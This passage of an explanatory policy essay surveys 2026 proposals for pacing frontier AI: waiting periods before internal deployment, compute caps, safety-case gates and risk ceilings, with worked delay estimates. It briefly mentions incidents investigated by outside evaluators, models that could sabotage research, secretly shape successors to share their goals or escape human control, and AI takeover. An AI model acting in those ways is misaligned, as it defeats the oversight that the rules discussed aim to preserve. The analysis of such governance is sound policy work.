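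This would be harder if a company published its conditions for resuming before it stopped. An outsider could check a condition such as "when a monitor covers every run in which a model uses tools", but not "only when we are confident". Anthropic set exit criteria for its teams in April but didn't publish them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan he wanted predictable and verifiable pacing across all the leading companies instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought the companies still lacked serious measures to prevent such incidents and should use the extra time to build them.

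Outside access has improved somewhat. In September, Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR at least eight weeks to investigate its four break-ins, with wide access to records and staff. It also promised outside evaluators permanent access, roughly equal to that of employees, and Amodei wrote in November that this work had begun. These evaluators can check whether Anthropic keeps its promises and can report incidents. But Anthropic still sets the standard for resuming work and decides when it has met that standard.

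## Rules proposed for the pace of AI, August to December 2026

Between August and December 2026, forecasters, economists and eventually Anthropic's chief executive proposed rules that would bind every leading developer, instead of leaving each company to decide for itself when to slow down. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sorts such rules into three types:

- **Input limits** restrict the resources, mainly computing power, that companies spend on making AI better.
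- **Speed limits** allow only so much progress at a time.
- **Safety gates** require developers to meet safety standards before they go further.

An input limit or a speed limit slows a company even if its safeguards are excellent, so both restrict absolute speed. A safety gate restricts speed relative to safety readiness, because a company can move faster by making its models safe sooner.

Leicht thinks people can want slower progress without agreeing about safety requirements. Someone who opposes detailed safety laws might still support pacing because it gives institutions and defenders time to adapt, which makes a drastic government crackdown less likely. He expects politicians to act soon, and worries that without a better plan they will shut down one or two laboratories or ban new models.

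### Amodei's five principles

Amodei proposed five principles for a US law in his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
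2. **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test every frontier model. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve later models.
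5. **Pacing the frontier.** Companies couldn't train or deploy models above certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei's plan combines the two approaches. The wait limits absolute speed, because it is as long for a safe model as for a dangerous one. The government's power to block models and the rule about capability levels make the allowed speed depend on safety. The wait would still limit speed if the judgements about safety were wrong.

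Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei would protect the American lead with export controls on chips, limits on China's remote use of datacenters, and better security. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the United States can slow its research and keep its lead, because its real advantage is having about nine times China's AI computing power. Lifland thinks the American lead is far too short for the many years of slower progress he considers necessary, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement.

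*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports two of Amodei's conditions: that states stay free to pass stricter laws, and that obeying the federal law doesn't protect a company from being sued for harm. Mowshowitz disagrees with the premise that good management and moderate caution can make the risks very small, and thinks Anthropic's best practice is far from adequate. If he is right, the fifth principle could fail to stop dangerous models even if every company obeyed it, because it would require too little protection.

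In September, Pachocki said OpenAI would keep building its automated researcher, at a pace determined by confidence in safety. This position was closer to Amodei's fifth principle than to his waiting period.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and say AI will be a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs whom Stanton interviewed, expects the Trump administration to veto any AI law they pass.

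### Waiting periods

Amodei's argument for a wait is that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. At one extreme, AI companies have used models for years to write routine code for their own research. At the other, a model could build its successor without anybody understanding how. A wait slows the loop between one model and the next, so nobody has to decide how much automation is too much or how fast AI improved in the past.

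He suggests starting at 60 to 90 days and letting a government agency lengthen the period substantially. Anthropic itself adopted 14 days as an experiment that it may extend. During those days, its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the shorter period as a sign of investor pressure to keep up with competitors.

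During a wait, staff continue their research with the newest model they are allowed to use. Suppose each generation of models takes eight months of work at the original pace, and each new generation doubles the pace. Without a wait, the first four generations take 8, 4, 2 and 1 months. With a two-month wait, the company spends the first two months of each later generation working at the older model's pace, so the four generations take 8, 5, 3 and 2 months. The table shows the results for other waits, using the same invented figures.

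| Wait | Months until the fourth generation | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 0 |
| Half a month | 15.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 months | 18 | 3 |
| 3 months | 19 | 4 |
| 6 months | 22 | 7 |
| 9 months | 24.5 | 9.5 |

The total delay is longer than the wait because the company loses time at every generation after the first. The delay also becomes proportionally larger as progress accelerates. A two-month wait lengthens the second generation from four months to five, but it doubles the fourth from one month to two. A waiting period therefore becomes stricter automatically when AI research speeds up, unlike a limit set at a fixed multiple of past progress.

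The AI Futures Project's model of AI progress is much more detailed, but its estimates follow a similar pattern.

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very wide ranges. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. For the shorter one, he assumes that it stays in force the whole time AI is taking over AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to look further ahead and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

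The assumption about incremental improvements matters because Amodei's rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could make five improvements, none of them significant, and use each one immediately, even if together they amounted to a new generation. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes closing this loophole by comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small improvements add up until they trigger the rule.

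Her post also describes how a wait could work. The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights, and can then use that version only for safety testing until the wait ends. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90 as models develop problems that take longer to find. An auditor could end the wait early in an emergency, such as an attack that only the new model can stop. The developer could still legally train the model further during the wait. If the wait blocked training too, developers would have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and better algorithms would pile up unused until training resumed.

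Enforcing any of these rules requires knowing which model a company used for which work. The exemption for safety work makes this harder, since a model that helps researchers fix a fault may also help them learn how to build a better model. A waiting period also lets a company use a model that failed its safety tests as soon as the period ends, unless another rule forbids it.

The main weakness is that the proposed waiting periods are short. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei hoped pacing would give an extra year or two, whereas a 60-day wait gives about four months. The AI Futures Project has suggested longer periods. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, proposed that companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would also delay when models could sabotage research or secretly shape their successors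 to share their goals. In November, Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggested six months, or a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for AI research.

### Limits on computing power

A government can also limit how much computing power companies use for AI research. The simplest version in the August proposals is a temporary pause, during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A milder version requires them to use at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving about 5% for everything else.

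Auditors often can't tell safety research from capability research, so Lifland and colleagues would require companies to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%, and auditors would check that they had. A company that disguised capability research as safety work would then be giving that research to its competitors.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a single cap on capability research, such as 15% of a company's computing power. In their example, a company that isn't pacing itself uses 64% for capability research and 19% for serving customers. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a very rapid rise in AI capabilities driven by automated research) by a year.

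A model by the economist Li Gan makes it possible to check this roughly. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, assumes that research speeds up with the square root of the computing power spent on it, and that total computing power doubles every six months. Research capacity then doubles every 12 months. Gan follows the AI Futures Project in supposing that at full speed, AI takes 18 months to get from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly all mental work. If a company cuts capability research from 64% to 15% at the start, the new length T in months is given by

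2^(T/12) − 1 = √(64/15) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

T comes to about 27 months, a delay of nine months. That is close enough to the one-year estimate to make it plausible, though both figures depend on the same forecasters' view of how AI progress works. By the same calculation, leaving 5% for capability research would cause a delay of about 17 months.

A cap on the share of computing power loosens as the total grows. With computing power growing fourfold a year, 15% of the total after a little over 12 months equals 64% of the total at the start. A cap on the amount wouldn't loosen in this way. Westover suggests setting that cap at zero, or at 10% of what companies were spending at the end of 2026.

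A cap on AI R&D compute works best early, while a waiting period before deployment works best later, when new models would otherwise arrive very quickly. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better, and would combine the two if that were politically feasible.

Leicht's first objection to limits on inputs is that companies can easily game them. Dean and Larsen (2026) have worked out an auditing scheme. Companies would log and classify every job that runs on their chips. They would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from those they had not labelled as capability research. An independent auditor would check the figures. A company could still run experiments on computers outside the scheme or mislabel its projects, but Dean and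 Larsen think strong audits could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of all computing power, a company under a 15% cap might be using 21%, and its research would run about 18% faster than the cap allows.

The effect on safety depends on where the freed computing power goes. If all of it goes to customers, progress slows but nobody builds extra protection. Slower progress also keeps people exposed to each level of capability for longer, which adds to the state risk described earlier. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking computing power for safety research from customers with taking it from capability research. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance to 51% without slowing capabilities. Rules that also slow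 capability research lower the chance by at most about one more percentage point for the same loss of service to customers.

Those percentages depend on guesses about how well safety research works, but they are a reason to care at least as much about the minimum for safety research as about the cap on capability research. The August proposals set the share for safety research at 25%, while a 15% cap on capability research does not by itself guarantee safety research any share.

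### Blocking models whose safety case fails

Safety-case-based pacing, as Westover calls it, ties speed directly to safety. A company would have to convince independent auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape human control, and halt development if it couldn't. This is a stricter form of Amodei's fifth principle and is close to what Pachocki wants. Nobody can estimate the delay in advance, because it depends on how long the safeguards take.

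Westover's best-known objection is that it resembles driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should brake earlier, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. AI development also takes time to stop, because companies may appeal against a decision, research continues while auditors deliberate, and rivals don't stop at the same time.

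A safety-case rule can account for the speed of progress by including a margin, as the early frameworks did with their buffers. Suppose models become dangerous at 140 points on a capability scale, progress runs at 2 points a month, and a company takes four months to stop once auditors object. The auditors then have to object by 132 points. If progress doubles in speed, they have to object by 124.

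But the margin only works if the estimated stopping time is right. If stopping really takes eight months, the slower company overshoots the danger line by 8 points and the faster one by 16. The braking argument therefore supports a speed limit alongside a safety case, since halving the speed halves the overshoot from the same misjudgement. It doesn't show that a speed limit can replace a safety case, because a slow company that never checks how close it is to the danger line will still eventually cross it.

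A rule that only assesses models would also miss the risk of theft, because a company's methods may be dangerous in the wrong hands before it has built any dangerous model. This is less of a problem for Amodei's version, which also asks for better security and under which the government could block training and internal use as well as releases. It would still have to cover stolen algorithms, which someone could use without the company's weights.

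The most serious objection is that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Westover expects that auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements, companies would press them to approve, and dangerous models would go ahead with official approval. If auditors instead insisted on a compelling case, they would block every such model, and the rule would become a pause. Westover also accepts that the rule might stop development for too long, which could let an adversary get ahead and would delay AI's benefits. The outcome depends largely on who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear.

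This form of pacing may also leave the public knowing less about what AI models can do. A company that expects auditors to count every misbehaviour against it has a reason to release less and to avoid tests in which its models might misbehave. A promise to stop later is also hard for rivals to believe. Westover thinks a company does more to persuade others to join it by slowing down now, at real cost.

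Some of these complaints also apply to fixed limits. Companies can still lobby over the number. Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period its own chief executive recommends for the law. Legislators would also need some judgement about danger to choose 15% over 50%, or 60 days over 600, but they would only have to make it once, which gives companies fewer chances to lobby.

The best argument for judging safety directly is that fixed limits also slow useful, safe work. Larsen and Dean count any project with a positive effect on capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Much alignment research would then have to share the 15% cap with other capability research. A narrower definition would spare that work but open a large loophole. Fixed limits treat careful and reckless companies alike, so a company can't earn a higher limit by making its models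 safer.

Lifland still wants the government to be able to block models. He sees many huge problems with that power, but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. His disagreement with Amodei is about which tool to rely on most for now.

### A ceiling on risk

Lifland and colleagues regard pauses, caps and waiting periods as imperfect substitutes for a direct limit on risk. Their ideal rule would set such a limit, for example by requiring each company to create less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by independent assessors.

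Such a rule would give companies incentives that a cap can't. If a safer kind of AI needed ten times as much computing power, companies would have a reason to agree to use it, because it would put each of them further below the ceiling. A company with a strong safety case could go ahead and use its better models for safety research.

A company at the limit of a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each month has about an 11% chance of causing one within a year. If four companies are each at the limit and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe within a year is about 38%. A government would therefore also need to limit the total risk across companies, or lower each company's limit whenever another company reached the frontier.

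A ceiling can also conflict with the wish to stay ahead of other countries. Gan asks when a government could promise both a limit on monthly risk and a delay of no more than a year. In the scenario that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project's judgements, the final model without extra protection would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. Each halving would take 2.9 months even if a company used all its computing power for safety, which makes about 17 months in total. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so with a delay of up to a year the government has at most 30 months.

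A government can't keep both the ceiling and the deadline if safety research is less than about 57% as productive as the scenario assumes (17.2 ÷ 30). At half the assumed productivity, the work would take over 34 months. Nobody has measured this productivity, so a government can't know in advance which of the two it might have to give up.

Gan's most promising plan is to do safety research first. If a company spends a year on it while its computing power quadruples, it can then follow its original development schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put much of the rest into more safety research. In the scenario, such a plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, if safety research is just productive enough for the plan to work. This assumes that lessons from today's models will still protect people from much stronger ones. Amodei's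 explanation for not pausing in 2023 was that researchers learn too little from weak models, so he might doubt that a year of research would carry over so well.

The main weakness of a risk ceiling is that the risk must be estimated without a record of past AI catastrophes to check the estimate against. Two competent assessors might differ by a factor of ten, in which case one would allow a company to continue while the other would shut it down. Lifland and colleagues accept that such a subjective rule would be more vulnerable than the others to a malicious or incompetent government.

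### Crude limits as a stopgap

The rules that are easiest to enforce are the least closely connected to danger.

| Rule | What it limits | What someone must observe | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Speed | Which model a company uses for AI research | About 2 months to full automation of AI research |
| 15% cap on capability research | Speed | How a company uses its computing power | About a year |
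| Minimums for customers and safety research | Speed, with support for safety | The same, and what safety research the company publishes | About 17 months, by the rough calculation above |
| Blocking models without a good safety case | Speed relative to safety | Whether the evidence of safety is convincing | As long as safeguards take |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | Speed relative to safety | The chance of a catastrophe | As long as safeguards take |

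Gan describes a choice between two kinds of uncertainty. A limit on computing power makes the dates of future models fairly predictable but leaves the risk uncertain, because nobody knows how much protection the extra time will produce. A risk ceiling keeps the risk at a chosen level but leaves the dates uncertain. A government will prefer the limit if it worries mainly about losing its lead, and the ceiling if it worries mainly about losing control of AI. But a ceiling requires a way to measure the risk, which the 2026 attempts to measure safety readiness didn't produce.

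*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) makes a theoretical case for limiting speed while people are still learning whether a technology is good or dangerous. In its model, people learn by developing the technology further, which they can't undo, and by waiting. The company developing it may know more than the regulator, and gains more from success, or suffers less from failure, than everyone else. The paper proves that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by limiting how far the technology may advance in each period and revising the limit as evidence comes in. The company can still go slower than the limit if it privately learns something bad, which benefits everyone, but it can't exceed the limit to take a gamble that is bad for society.

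Of the rules with this guarantee, only this kind of limit never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it halfway. That is attractive for a law that companies will keep trying to change. But the proof assumes a single company without rivals and a regulator who can work out the best pace from its own evidence. It also supports a limit that changes with what people learn, so it is a weaker argument for a fixed 60 days than for Amodei's proposal to let an agency lengthen the period.

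The supporters of fixed limits mostly present them as temporary. Westover lists them as a stopgap while companies improve their security and researchers develop a science of risk assessment. Larsen and Dean say the year gained from a 15% cap would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use it to set up something more durable. Leicht, who proposes a sequence of limits and gates, also assumes that one kind of rule isn't enough.

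Using a crude limit in this way is reasonable because one of the two possible mistakes is worse than the other. A year's delay loses a year of benefits and part of a lead over rivals if AI turns out to be easier to make safe than people feared. But if it turns out to be harder, that year may be the only chance to find out before the models are too capable to control. This argument weakens as the delay grows, especially if China doesn't slow down too. It also fails if nobody uses the time to improve safety, since a company can comply with a cap for a year and be no better protected at the end.

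A stopgap also needs a way to end. Unless it is updated, a cap on a share of computing power becomes ineffective within about a year, whether or not safeguards have caught up. A long waiting period could keep restricting companies that no longer need it. A law could start with a fixed wait and let an agency shorten it for companies that pass demanding outside tests. Auditors might still give in to pressure, so the law would also need a minimum wait that no safety case could remove.
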